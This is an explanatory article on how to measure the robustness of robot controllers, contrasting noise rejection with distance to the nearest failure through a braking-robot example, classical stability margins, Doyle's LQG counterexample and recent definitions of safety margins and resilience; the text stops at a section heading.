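# Robustness of robot controllers as the distance to the nearest failure

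## What does it mean for a robot controller to be robust?

A robot controller is the rule that turns a robot's measurements into actions. Engineers may write the rule by hand, or a computer may learn it by trial and error or from examples. A learned controller is usually called a policy. Many times a second, the controller on a wheeled warehouse robot takes readings from a laser scanner and the wheels, then sets the motors and brakes. Each action changes the robot's position and speed, which changes the next reading and therefore the next action. The controller and the robot in its environment, affecting each other in this way, form a closed loop.

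A controller is robust if the closed loop keeps working when conditions differ from those its designer assumed. This definition is meaningful only if we specify what counts as working and what the designer assumed. The requirement is the condition that a run must meet, such as "does not fall" or "stops before the obstacle". The nominal condition is the setting for which engineers designed the controller or in which the policy learned. A deviation is any change from the nominal condition.

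A standard exercise in control shows all of these. A pole is hinged on a cart, and the controller keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, take a cart of 1 kg and a push of 10 newtons as the nominal condition, and require the pole's angle and the cart's position to stay within set limits. The controller succeeds under the nominal condition, but it lets the pole fall when the push is increased to 20 newtons and nothing else changes.

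Engineers use "robust" in two senses. The first is noise rejection, which means that everyday random disturbances hardly move the closed loop from its intended behaviour. The second is that conditions would have to change a great deal before the controller violated its requirement. The size of the smallest change that causes a violation is the distance to failure. Feedback helps with both, and LibreTexts' *Robust stability in SISO systems*, a textbook chapter, lists the damping of noise and the imperfection of every model of a machine among the reasons to use it.

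### Four kinds of deviation

Some deviations are fixed parameters of the environment or the robot, such as floor friction or payload weight. Each keeps one value for the whole run, so a single number describes the deviation. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) distinguishes training methods that vary parameters, which typically hold them constant within a run, from methods that apply outside forces.

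Describing a force over time, such as a push on a walking robot, requires its direction, its duration and the moment in the stride at which it arrives, as well as its strength. *The validation of new phase-dependent gait stability measures* (Jin, Kistemaker et al., 2021) had to fix the other three before testing how strong a push simple simulated walkers could survive. It used a constant push or pull on each leg, starting when the hip angle passed zero and lasting 0.1 s.

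Sensor errors change what the controller receives without changing the world itself. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that had learned to insert a battery into a computer mouse using camera images. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only a third when the images were blurred. Brightening the images altered them about seven times as much as blurring did, yet barely reduced performance. The obvious measure of a deviation's size can therefore be a poor guide to the harm it does.

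Finally, a run can begin from an unfamiliar starting state, with the robot standing in a different place or its arm in a different posture. This often hurts performance. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports on a policy trained only on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In a harder version of the test, changing the robot's initial state lowered the success rate by 36.5 percentage points, more than any other change.

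Other papers classify deviations differently. Chen and colleagues put delays in one class of their own and errors between the command and the motor in another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates starting states, observations and the physics of the environment, and adds changes in how the hardware executes the policy. A constant delay, or a motor that always delivers a tenth less than the command, can be treated as a fixed parameter, and the choice of class matters little. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks, also distinguishes deviations by their source, separating random disturbances from adversarial ones, which a person or program chooses in order to do harm.

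Robustness to one kind of deviation is no evidence of robustness to another, as Wibowo and colleagues stress. Chen and colleagues' comparison of training methods supports this. The method that performed best under changed physics and delays did not perform best under sensor and motor errors. When several deviations acted together, the two strongest methods both fell below half their normal score, worse than under any of the deviations alone.

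### A robot that must stop

A small example makes the difference between noise rejection and distance to failure concrete. A robot moves at 2 m/s towards an obstacle 1.0 m ahead and must stop before it. Between detecting the obstacle and braking there is a reaction delay of *t* seconds, during which the robot covers 2*t* metres. Then it brakes as hard as the floor allows. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the gravitational acceleration times the friction coefficient, the same formula that the University of Idaho gives for cars on a level road. Altogether:

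stopping distance = 2*t* + 4 / (2 × 9.81 × friction)

In the nominal condition, the friction is 0.6 and the delay is 0.1 s. The robot rolls 0.20 m before braking and 0.34 m while braking, so it stops after 0.54 m, with 0.46 m to spare.

Suppose that on ordinary days the friction coefficient varies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the delay between 0.08 and 0.12 s. The stopping distance then ranges from 0.47 m to 0.61 m. This 14 cm spread describes how the closed loop behaves under everyday variation, and anyone could get a fair estimate of it by watching the robot for a week.

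How far friction and delay must change before the robot hits the obstacle is another matter, and a week of watching would not reveal it. The formula does:

| Friction | Delay (s) | Stopping distance (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 | stops |
| 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 | stops |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.71 | stops |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.94 | stops |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.11 | hits |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.02 | hits |

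The controller tolerates a friction of 0.4 or a delay of 0.3 s alone, but not both together. Testing one parameter at a time will miss such failures. We also need a definition of distance to decide which of the two failing rows in the table is nearer to the nominal condition, because one changes only friction, while the other changes friction less but triples the delay.

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which makes robots that carry loads, describes the same test for real robots in *Test braking distance*. The person commissioning the robot drives it at a cardboard box, lets it brake, and measures the remaining gap. They do this five times at each speed, with the heaviest load and with the lightest that the robot will carry in production, and also on the steepest slope. The suggested pass mark is a gap of 215 mm, or 65 mm where staff wear safety shoes.

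That gap is an output margin, which measures how far the outcome stayed from violating the requirement, in millimetres of floor. It does not show how much slipperier the floor could become before the robot failed to stop in time. The manufacturer addresses such changes by setting limits. According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, the robot stops within its protective field, the zone that its scanners monitor, if payload, centre of mass, inertia and friction are within specification. Neither these limits nor the brake test shows how far beyond specification the robot would still stop within that field.

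The formula omits mass because a heavier robot presses harder on the floor and gets proportionally more grip. But MiR warns in the manual that a heavier payload lengthens the braking distance, presumably because real brakes can supply only limited force. An analysis based on the formula alone would wrongly treat payload as irrelevant.

### Steady behaviour can sit close to failure

A controller can keep the stopping distance nearly constant without being safer, as a second controller for the same robot shows. The original always brakes at full force, while the new one brakes gently, adjusting the force as it goes so that the robot stops exactly 0.10 m short of the obstacle. Within the everyday range of friction and delay it succeeds every time, so it rejects noise perfectly and the spread in stopping distance falls from 14 cm to zero.

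As friction falls, the gentle controller has to brake harder to stop at its target, and when the floor is slippery enough it brakes at full force, just like the original. Both controllers start hitting the obstacle at exactly the same friction, and the same holds for delay. The gentle controller is steadier, but it is no farther from failure in either parameter.

The gentle controller does worse with sensor errors. If the range sensor reads 0.12 m too long, the robot aims for a spot beyond the front of the obstacle and hits it. With the same error, the full-force controller would start braking 0.12 m late but still stop 0.34 m short of the obstacle. The gentle controller is much better under everyday variation, but much worse when judged by the smallest sensor error that causes a collision.

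Experiments with learned controllers suggest the same thing. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, trained three controllers to steer a simulated wheeled robot round an oil platform from overhead camera images. One learned from demonstrations with traffic cones and barriers in the way, one from demonstrations with only cones, and one from demonstrations on an empty platform. They added random noise to the images until each controller's planned path shifted by more than a set amount, which happened at about the same noise level for all three.

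Then a neural network made small, realistic changes to the scene, such as moving or removing an obstacle, until each controller planned the path that the researchers wanted. The controller trained with all the obstacles needed the smallest changes and ended closest to the desired path, and the one trained on the empty platform did worst. Smith and Ramamoorthy attribute the worst result to that controller not responding to obstacles at all, which the noise test had not revealed.

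The experiment measures distance to failure only indirectly. It measures the change that makes a failing scene work again, whereas distance to failure is the change from a working condition to the nearest failing one, and the two may differ. It does show that controllers can respond similarly to noise but very differently to meaningful changes in the scene.

Jin and colleagues found a similar gap in walking, with a cleaner measure. Their simulated walkers have no controller and swing down a gentle slope, so the result concerns the mechanics of walking. For each of several hundred round-footed designs, they computed a widely used index of how fast the effects of tiny random bumps in the floor grow, and compared it with the largest single step up or down that the walker survived. The index predicted that step size poorly. Another of their measures, which tracks what happens to small disturbances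 at the instant the foot lands, correlated with it reasonably well, so small disturbances can be informative, but nobody could have known in advance which measure would work.

### Why learned controllers changed the emphasis

One line of algebra is enough to analyse the braking robot. Control engineers have long had comparable tools for more complicated machines, such as stability margins, which measure how much the model of a system can change before the closed loop becomes unstable. These tools need a model that somebody can write down and analyse. Smith and Ramamoorthy consider them poorly suited to controllers built on deep neural networks. Such a network has no short equation into which one could put a friction of 0.4 and read off the result, so one has to run the closed loop and observe what happens.

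Most of that running, and most of the learning, takes place in simulation. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe a small simulated car that learned to drive between two boundary lines without crossing them or speeding. It succeeded in the nominal simulation, but when they changed how strongly the car responded to steering and speed commands, as a real car's motors might, the same policy drove erratically and crossed the line. Every policy that moves from a simulator to a real machine meets some deviation like this, because no simulator models friction, mass and motors exactly. The policy's owner therefore needs to know how large a deviation it can tolerate.

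The way policies learn adds to the problem, because a policy learns to collect reward, a running score that its designers hope will reflect the requirement, and the two can differ. Chen and colleagues compared policies that open a drawer with a robot arm. Two of them both scored 99.6%, but one kept the arm's joints within their permitted range in 84% of runs and the other in none.

Training for robustness helps, but less so as conditions get worse. In the same study, policies from robust training methods scored 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones at the mildest of four levels of deviation, on a scale set by two fixed reference scores. At the most severe level, both groups scored lower and the gap was 5.1 points. These are averages over many tasks at chosen levels of deviation, so we cannot tell from them where any particular policy starts to fail.

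There are early signs that learned controllers also fail with less warning than hand-designed ones. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds on several simulated systems. Testing 300 randomly chosen deviations on an automatic cruise control turned up one failure of the hand-designed controller and 55 of the learned one. On a water tank, however, the hand-designed controller failed slightly more often, and the researchers offered the comparison only as an observation because their study was designed to test a search method. Their maps of safe and unsafe conditions are more worrying than the counts. With the hand-designed controllers, the output margin often shrank smoothly as conditions moved away from nominal, which gave some warning of failure. With the learned ones it tended to drop abruptly, and such a controller can pass every everyday trial by a wide margin yet fail under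 a slightly larger deviation.

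## What do noise rejection and stability margins measure?

Control engineers could put a number on each sense of "robust" long before anyone trained a policy. They compute both numbers from a linear model, in which doubling every input doubles every output. No robot is linear, but many behave almost linearly near one operating point, such as a pole on a cart when it is nearly upright. Questions about the closed loop often have exact answers for linear models.

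A linear system shaken at a steady frequency settles into an oscillation at the same frequency, with a different size and timing. The gain at that frequency is the size of the oscillation divided by the size of the shaking. The phase is the shift in timing, measured as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full cycle. A system's transfer function *G* gives its gain and phase at every frequency.

### Noise rejection is an average

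White noise is a random disturbance that contains all frequencies at equal strength. Under white noise the output of a stable closed loop never comes to rest, but its variance settles at a fixed value. For noise of unit strength, that value is the square of the H2 norm of *G*, the transfer function from the disturbance to the output:

output variance = (H2 norm of *G*)² = (1/2π) × ∫ |*G*(ω)|² dω

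Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, and |*G*(ω)| is the gain at that frequency. The integral adds up the squared gain over all frequencies, so a high gain in a narrow band contributes little. In a lecture on optimal control, Peet says that the H2 norm has no direct interpretation and justifies it by this link to noise.

Linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG, is the standard way to make such a number as small as possible. The designer supplies a linear model of the plant, which is the machine without its controller. The designer also states how strong the random disturbances and the sensor noise are, and sets penalties *Q* and *R* for straying from the target and for control effort. LQG then finds the controller with the lowest long-run average of

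*x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*

where *x* is the state of the plant (its positions and speeds, say) and *u* is the control action. The solution has two halves. A Kalman filter estimates the state by correcting the model's predictions with each new measurement, and it corrects more strongly when the designer has declared the sensors to be good. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) then multiplies the estimated state by fixed gains to produce the action. An engineer can design each half as if the other did not exist, and together they are still optimal. With suitably weighted outputs the cost is a squared H2 norm, so LQG is, as Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, put it, a method for optimising the H2 norm. It is noise rejection taken as far as a linear controller can take it.

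### The worst case is a peak

The H-infinity norm uses the same gain curve but takes its highest point:

H-infinity norm of *G* = the largest |*G*(ω)| over all frequencies ω

With several inputs and outputs, the gain at each frequency is the largest singular value of *G*, which is the most that *G* can amplify any combination of inputs. For any disturbance, the energy of the output is at most the square of this norm times the energy of the disturbance.

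A springy robot arm shows how far the two norms can diverge. Suppose it behaves like a mass on a spring, with the transfer function 1/(*s*² + 2ζ*s* + 1) from force to position, where ζ measures the damping, *s* = *j*ω, and *j* is the square root of −1. At ζ = 0.5, the H2 norm is 0.71 and the H-infinity norm is 1.15. Reducing ζ to 0.05 raises them to 2.24 and 10.0. White noise then moves the arm about three times as much, while a force that pushes in time with the arm's own swing moves it almost nine times as much. The noise has a smaller effect because its power is spread over all frequencies, and only a little of it falls where the arm is sensitive.

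Both norms so far describe disturbances that enter the loop from outside, but a motor that delivers less force than the model predicts changes the loop itself.

### How far one loop can change

Let *L* be the loop transfer function, the gain and phase shift that a signal picks up in one pass through the controller and the plant. Feedback subtracts the returning signal, so if *L* equals −1 at some frequency, an oscillation at that frequency is fed back with the same size and sign and sustains itself. If a stable loop changes gradually, it becomes unstable when *L* first equals −1 at some frequency.

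*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) multiplies *L* by a factor *f* to represent the difference between the model and the real machine, with *f* = 1 for a perfect model. The gain margin is the range of positive real values of *f* around 1 for which the loop stays stable. The phase margin is the smallest phase shift, in either direction, that makes the loop unstable when the gain stays the same. A worn motor or a low battery changes the gain, while a slow processor changes the phase by delaying the signal.

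They work this out for the loop

*L* = 25 / (*s*³ + 10*s*² + 10*s* + 10)

which stays stable however far the gain falls and becomes unstable when it rises to 3.6 times its nominal value. The phase margin is 29.1 degrees at 1.78 radians per second, which corresponds to an extra delay of about 0.29 s.

*Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the American military specification for flight control, which required stability margins to cover modelling errors, ageing and wear, and calibration mistakes during maintenance. These are all deviations in the sense of the previous section, not noise.

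Gain and phase margins each change one thing at a time, so they have the same blind spot as testing the braking robot's friction and delay separately. To find the smallest combined change, Seiler and colleagues write *f* = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), where δ is a complex number that can alter gain and phase together and is zero for a perfect model. The loop reaches the edge of stability when *f* × *L* = −1. Solving for δ gives

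δ = 2(1 + *L*)/(1 − *L*)

and the smallest |δ| over all frequencies is the disk margin. For the loop above it is 0.46. The change that achieves it raises the gain by 23% and shifts the phase by 23 degrees. That is less than a tenth of the gain increase that the loop tolerates on its own, and about four fifths of the phase shift.

Seiler and colleagues also give an example with a much wider gap. The loop has a phase margin of 45 degrees, the usual rule of thumb, and a gain margin from 0.2 to 2.1, but a small combined change in gain and phase destabilises it. They regard this as a particular danger of automated design, since an optimiser with many free parameters can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to combined changes. Engineers who designed controllers by hand on graph paper rarely had enough freedom to produce such a loop.

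### Many changes at once

A robot with several joints has several loops, and a single factor *f* may not describe how the real machine differs from its model. Engineers therefore collect all the differences in a block Δ and call the rest of the closed loop *M*. Signals pass from *M* into Δ and back. The size of Δ is its H-infinity norm, the most it can amplify any signal.

The small-gain theorem gives a condition for stability. If *M* and Δ are each stable, and

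(size of Δ) × (H-infinity norm of *M*) < 1

then the whole loop is stable, because every signal shrinks on each trip round. When Δ may be any stable linear system, the bound is also exact: some Δ of size 1 divided by the H-infinity norm of *M* does destabilise the loop. That number is the stability radius, the size of the smallest unstructured perturbation that causes instability. The worst-case gain that describes outside disturbances thus also measures how far the model can be wrong.

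"Unstructured" means that Δ may connect any signal to any other, and this can make a great difference. An example from Lehtomaki and colleagues has two actuators, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and two states:

rate of change of *x*₁ = −*x*₁ + *u*₁ + 50*u*₂

rate of change of *x*₂ = −*x*₂ + *u*₂

The controller sets *u*₁ = −*x*₁ and *u*₂ = −*x*₂. The loop stays stable even if either actuator, or both, becomes a thousand times stronger. But if 8% of the first command leaks into the second actuator with its sign reversed, then when the first actuator moves *x*₁, the leak comes back multiplied by 50 and the loop becomes unstable. Testing one loop at a time would not reveal this, yet the military specification of the day required such tests, with every other path held at its nominal value. Lehtomaki and colleagues objected that in a real aircraft a change of speed or altitude alters the effect of all the control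 surfaces at once.

The H-infinity norm of *M* in this example is 14.4, so the stability radius is 0.069. It is a little below 0.08 because Δ may also shift the timing of the leak. But if the designer knows that the actuators cannot leak into each other, 0.069 is far too pessimistic. The structured singular value, written μ, takes such knowledge into account. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it at each frequency as

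μ(*M*) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the permitted structure for which det(*I* − *M*Δ) = 0)

The determinant is zero when the loop is on the edge of instability, so the smallest structured perturbation that destabilises it has size exactly 1/μ. The margin for the whole loop is 1/μ at the frequency where μ is largest. If no structure is imposed, μ is the largest singular value of *M* and 1/μ is the stability radius. If each actuator can change only its own gain and phase, μ peaks at 0.5 in the two-actuator example, so the smallest destabilising change has size 2 and would have to reverse an actuator's direction. The same controller on the same plant is 0.069 or 2 away from instability, depending on which deviations the designer considers possible.

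Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard, as *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes, so no known method is fast for every large problem. Engineers therefore calculate lower and upper bounds on μ. Any destabilising Δ found by a search gives a lower bound, because the margin can be no larger than the size of that Δ. For the upper bound, *dkpy* (2025), a Python package for robust control, rescales the signals in the loop to make the largest singular value as small as possible. That value can never fall below μ, so it gives a margin that the loop certainly has. In the two-actuator example, rescaling shrinks the factor of 50 almost to zero and the bound falls to 0.5, the true value of μ. The software checks only a finite grid of frequencies, so it could miss a narrow peak between two grid points.

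### The best controller for the noise can be close to instability

LQR, which measures the whole state directly and needs no filter, combines excellent noise rejection with decent stability margins in the textbook setting. Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that a continuous-time LQR loop stays stable if the gain of every actuator falls by up to half or rises by any amount, or if every phase shifts by up to 60 degrees. With several actuators, this guarantee requires a diagonal effort penalty *R*, and they show that other choices of *R* can make the margins arbitrarily small.

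In 1978 John Doyle, then an engineer at Honeywell, settled whether LQG keeps any such guarantee once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state. It keeps none. The plant in the counterexample has two states, one actuator and one sensor:

rate of change of *x*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

rate of change of *x*₂ = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*

measurement *y* = *x*₁ + *v*

The disturbance *w* is white noise of strength σ, and the sensor noise *v* has strength 1. Without control, both states grow without bound. The controller minimises the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*², so a large *q* leads to tight control.

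The optimal controller has a simple form. It applies *u* = −*f* × (estimated *x*₁ + estimated *x*₂), where

*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*)

and the filter corrects both estimates by *d* times the difference between the measured and the predicted *y*, where

*d* = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the real actuator deliver *m* times the force that the controller commands, while the filter continues to assume *m* = 1. The plant and the filter have two states each, so a polynomial of degree four determines whether the closed loop is stable. All its coefficients must be positive, and only the last two depend on *m*:

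*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0

1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0

The second condition means that *m* must stay below 1 + 1/(*df*). With *q* = σ = 1, both *f* and *d* are 4.24, their product is 17.9, and an actuator 5.6% stronger than expected destabilises the loop. With *q* = σ = 60 the product is exactly 100, and 1% is enough. The first condition limits how weak the actuator may be, but the two are necessary and not sufficient. A full stability test gives slightly tighter lower limits:

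| *q* = σ | *f* = *d* | Gain may fall to | Gain may rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.92 | 1.056 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 0.93 | 1.010 |
| 1000 | 33.7 | 0.97 | 1.0009 |

Relaxing the demands does not make the design robust. Since *f* and *d* are always at least 4, their product is at least 16, and a gain error of 6.25% is always enough to destabilize the loop. The loop also tolerates little phase error. With *q* = σ = 1, it becomes unstable if the signal lags by an extra 9.0 degrees, equivalent to a delay of 0.13 s. A phase lead of only 3.4 degrees also destabilizes it, so the phase margin is 3.4 degrees by the two-sided definition.

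For a constant signal, the loop transfer function equals −*df*/(1 + *df*), which is −0.947 when *q* = σ = 1. A gain increase of 5.6% would bring it to the critical value of −1. As *q* and σ grow, *df* grows and this value moves closer to −1, although the controller remains optimal for the noise assumed in its design.

If the same regulator could measure both states, then with *q* = 1 its gain could fall to 0.47 of its nominal value or rise without limit without destabilizing the loop, and its phase margin would be 62 degrees. Using a filter to estimate the states removes this margin, even though the filter is optimal.

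### How typical is the counterexample?

The counterexample is unusual in that one disturbance enters both states at once with equal strength. More often a disturbance enters where the actuator does, like a gust or a bump that adds to the motor's force. Designing the filter for this kind of noise widens the margins substantially only if the designer also overstates the noise's strength. With the disturbance in the second equation alone and at strength 1, the gain may range from 0.91 to 1.08, hardly an improvement. At a declared strength of a million it may range from 0.52 to 6.05, and at still higher values the margins approach those of LQR. Control engineers call this method loop transfer recovery. It makes the filter rely less on its model, but the controller is then no longer optimal for the real noise. In Doyle's original version, no value of σ recovers the LQR margins.

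The plant is not especially hard to control. A conventional PID controller, which acts on the measured error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, can stabilise it and tolerate any gain above a third of the nominal value. One quick-acting tuning has a phase margin of 46 degrees, but it acts so fast that an extra delay of 0.08 s destabilises the loop, while the fragile LQG design tolerates 0.13 s. The PID controller is far more robust to changes in gain and somewhat less robust to delay, so the ranking of the two depends on which deviation matters.

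Learning a controller by trial and error does not avoid the problem. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) searched for a high-reward policy for a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant, with *q* and σ set to 1000, instead of solving the LQG equations. The best policy from 30,000 random starts scored only 8.3% worse than the optimum, but it became unstable when the gain rose by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%, or when the phase shifted by a third of a degree. They calculated the reward exactly from the model, so the fragility came from optimizing that reward, not from poor data.

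Venkataraman and Seiler found that adding stronger random disturbances during training shrank the margins on this plant. Noise enters the loop from outside, while an error in the actuator gain acts on the controller's own commands. A controller trained with strong disturbances reacts more sharply, which magnifies the effect of a wrong gain. When they instead varied the actuator gain at random during training, by up to 40%, the margins widened as the variation grew, but performance under ordinary noise got worse. The same method worked on a simplified flexible aircraft, where the optimal LQG controller also had a margin of about 1%. The aircraft result matters because that model was not designed to expose a weakness in LQG.

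Fragility also increases the amount of data needed to learn a controller. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that derive a controller from *N* recorded runs of a plant that is not known exactly. They proved a lower limit on how far the controller's LQG cost must exceed the optimum on average, which applies to every such algorithm once *N* is large enough. In a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example, they gave the effort penalty and the sensor noise the same small value *r*. The extra LQG cost then grows in proportion to 1/(*N* × *r*^1.5), although the optimal controller's LQG cost stays bounded. If *r* falls by a factor of 100, the algorithm needs a thousand times as many runs to do equally well. Reducing the sensor noise and effort penalty makes learning harder because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive and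 a small error in the model does more damage. They found the same growth for a plant that is stable on its own, so the effect does not require an unstable plant.

Lee and colleagues also show that LQR's guaranteed gain margin of one half to infinity holds in continuous time but not in discrete time, and robot controllers run on computers that act at discrete steps. In their discrete-time example, even with the whole state measured perfectly, a gain increase of less than 2√*r* destabilises the loop, and that limit shrinks to zero with *r*. They admit that the example is contrived and has no immediate physical application. The example rules out a general guarantee, so engineers have to check the margins of each design.

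### Where robot testing departs from these margins

A stability margin, as defined above, is already a distance to failure, so classical control covered failure as well as noise before the newer work on robots. Within control theory, the H2 norm and LQG deal with average behaviour under noise, while the margins, the small-gain theorem and μ deal with distance to failure. Robot testing is new only in what counts as a change and what counts as a failure.

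Stability margins measure how much a model, usually a linear one, can change before the system becomes unstable. They are expressed as gain factors, degrees, or the size of a block Δ. To find how heavy a payload an arm can carry, an engineer must first work out how added mass changes the model. This conversion is easy for a motor's strength, which is the gain. It may be impossible for a slippery floor, because a gripping wheel and a sliding wheel need different models, and no small Δ turns one into the other.

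The gap metric and related measures are a step towards a more general measure because they compare whole plants. In *Distance Measures, Robust Stability Conditions and Robust Performance Guarantees*, Papageorgiou and Lanzon define the distance between a nominal plant and a changed one as the size of the smallest perturbation that turns the first into the second. They give each closed loop a margin in the same units, again the reciprocal of an H-infinity norm. If the distance is smaller than the margin, the controller also stabilises the changed plant, provided that a further condition on the numbers of unstable modes in the two plants is met. An engineer can then model an aircraft at several weights and centres of gravity, choose one model as nominal, and measure its distance from the others. Controllers designed with related measures have flown on a Harrier jet. But Papageorgiou and Lanzon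 assume that every plant is linear and does not change with time, and each comparison needs a model of the changed plant.

The notion of failure is also narrow. For a stability margin, failure means instability. μ can also cover failures where the gain from disturbance to error exceeds a set bound, because engineers can write that bound as an extra block in Δ. Few robot requirements fit either form. The warehouse robot that stops 2 cm too late has hit the obstacle, even though its controller was stable. The pole can return to upright after the cart has run past its position limit.

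In a linear model, stability does not depend on the size of a disturbance. A push ten times as hard produces a response ten times as large, but in a stable model that response still dies away. Stability margins therefore do not measure the strongest push a walking robot can survive, because a stable linear model recovers from every push. Real robots fall because a foot slips or a motor reaches its limit, and the linear model includes neither. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that every linear model holds only for a certain range of inputs, which the people who supply the model rarely specify. Control theory has other tools for nonlinear machines, including Lyapunov functions, which are energy-like quantities that shrink along every run that starts close enough to the target.

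## How is the distance to the nearest failure defined?

A definition that covers slipping wheels, motors at their limit and requirements such as "stops before the obstacle" cannot rest on a linear model. It needs a list of numbers that describe the conditions, a rule that decides whether a run met the requirement, and a way to measure the size of a change. Let δ stand for the list of numbers, such as a friction coefficient and a delay, and δ₀ for its nominal value. The failure set *F* contains every δ under which the controller violates its requirement. Then

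distance to failure = minimum of ‖δ − δ₀‖ over all δ in *F*

The double bars stand for a norm, which turns a list of changes into a single size. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula does not depend on how the controller works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to an LQG design.

### Solving the braking example

The robot that moves at 2 m/s towards an obstacle 1.0 m away fails when

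2*t* + 0.204 / friction ≥ 1

where *t* is the reaction delay in seconds. Friction is a pure number and delay comes in seconds, so the two need a common scale before anyone can combine them. Suppose that a change of 0.1 in friction counts as one unit, and so does a change of 0.05 s in delay. The nominal condition is a friction of 0.6 and a delay of 0.1 s, so the size of a deviation is

√[((friction − 0.6) / 0.1)² + ((*t* − 0.1) / 0.05)²]

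If only friction changes, the robot starts to hit the obstacle at a friction of 0.255, which is 3.45 units from nominal. If only the delay changes, it starts to hit the obstacle at 0.330 s, or 4.60 units. To find the nearest failure when both can change, we solve the first formula for the delay at which the robot just touches the obstacle, *t* = 0.5 − 0.102 / friction. We then substitute this delay into the second formula and find the friction that minimizes the result. The nearest failure has a friction of 0.307 and a delay of 0.168 s, and is 3.23 units from nominal.

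Of the two failing rows in the earlier table, the one with a friction of 0.25 and the normal delay is therefore nearer, at 3.5 units. The one with a friction of 0.4 and a delay of 0.3 s is 4.5 units away.

The robot stops in time under every combination less than 3.23 units from nominal. Farther out, only some combinations fail. For instance, the robot still stops with normal friction and a delay of 0.3 s, which is 4 units from nominal.

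### One idea under several names

Crespo, Kenny and Giesy (2008), in *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, define the distance for control systems in general. They imagine a small ball around the nominal parameters that expands until it touches the failure set. The point of contact is the critical parameter value, and its distance from the nominal point is the parametric safety margin. If there are several requirements, they find the critical value for each and keep the nearest, so the designer also learns which requirement is violated first.

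If the controller already fails under the nominal condition, the distance is negative, and its size is how far the parameters would have to move before the controller met all its requirements. An automatic design program can then distinguish a controller that almost works from one that is far from working.

One test of this measure used eleven published controllers for a standard problem, two masses joined by a spring. Six parameters could vary: the two masses, two constants of the spring, the actuator lag and the loop gain error. The controller had to keep the system stable, damp the response to a sharp knock within 15 s, and keep its commands within a limit. Eight of the eleven failed under the nominal condition. One of these eight had the largest gain and phase margins of the eleven, a factor of 5.7 and 57 degrees, but it exceeded the command limit, so its margin for that requirement was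 minus infinity.

The best controller had a gain margin of only 1.4 and a parametric safety margin of 0.038. Converted to percentages, that safety margin allows simultaneous changes of up to 1.9% in each mass, 2.3% in the spring's stiffness and 0.9% in the gain. With stability as the only requirement, the safety margin would have been 0.437, more than eleven times as large. The choice of requirement can therefore account for most of the difference between this measure and a classical stability margin.

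In 2023, Zhang and colleagues defined a controller's robustness as the largest set of deviations under which it meets the requirement. They renamed this set tolerance in 2024. The distance to failure is the radius of the largest ball around the nominal point that fits inside the set. The full set is more informative than this radius, but it can have any shape, including separate pieces, and they consider it intractable to compute. In practice, they search for the smallest deviation that makes the controller violate the requirement.

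These versions describe each deviation by a few fixed numbers. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) consider disturbances that can change at every time step. They define resilience as the largest ε for which the requirement holds under every sequence of disturbances between −ε and ε. As they point out, this is also the size of the smallest disturbance that can break the requirement, so the definition is the same as before, except that each deviation is a whole sequence.

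Allowing a disturbance to change can shorten the distance a great deal. Suppose a robot follows a line and overcorrects, so that each step turns an error of 10 cm to the right into one of 9 cm to the left. With a disturbance *d* added at each step,

next error = −0.9 × error + *d*

Suppose the robot starts on the line and its error must stay within 10 cm. A constant disturbance *d* never pushes the error beyond *d*, so the robot tolerates 10 cm per step. A disturbance that alternates in time with the corrections builds the error up to ten times the disturbance's size, so over a long run the robot tolerates only 1 cm per step.

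Saoud and colleagues also prove that the resilience of a requirement "A and B" is the smaller of the resiliences of A and B, while the resilience of "A or B" can be greater than both. In one of their examples, the undisturbed state lands exactly on the border between two adjacent squares. The resilience is zero if the state must land in one particular square, but 0.5 if it may land in either. An engineer who tests alternatives separately could therefore underestimate the distance to the nearest failure.

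In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) search simultaneously for a controller and the largest disturbance it can tolerate. Their result therefore describes the best controller of a given form rather than an existing one. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) return to a fixed controller and let the permitted disturbance depend on the robot's state and action.

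### Recovering from a given push

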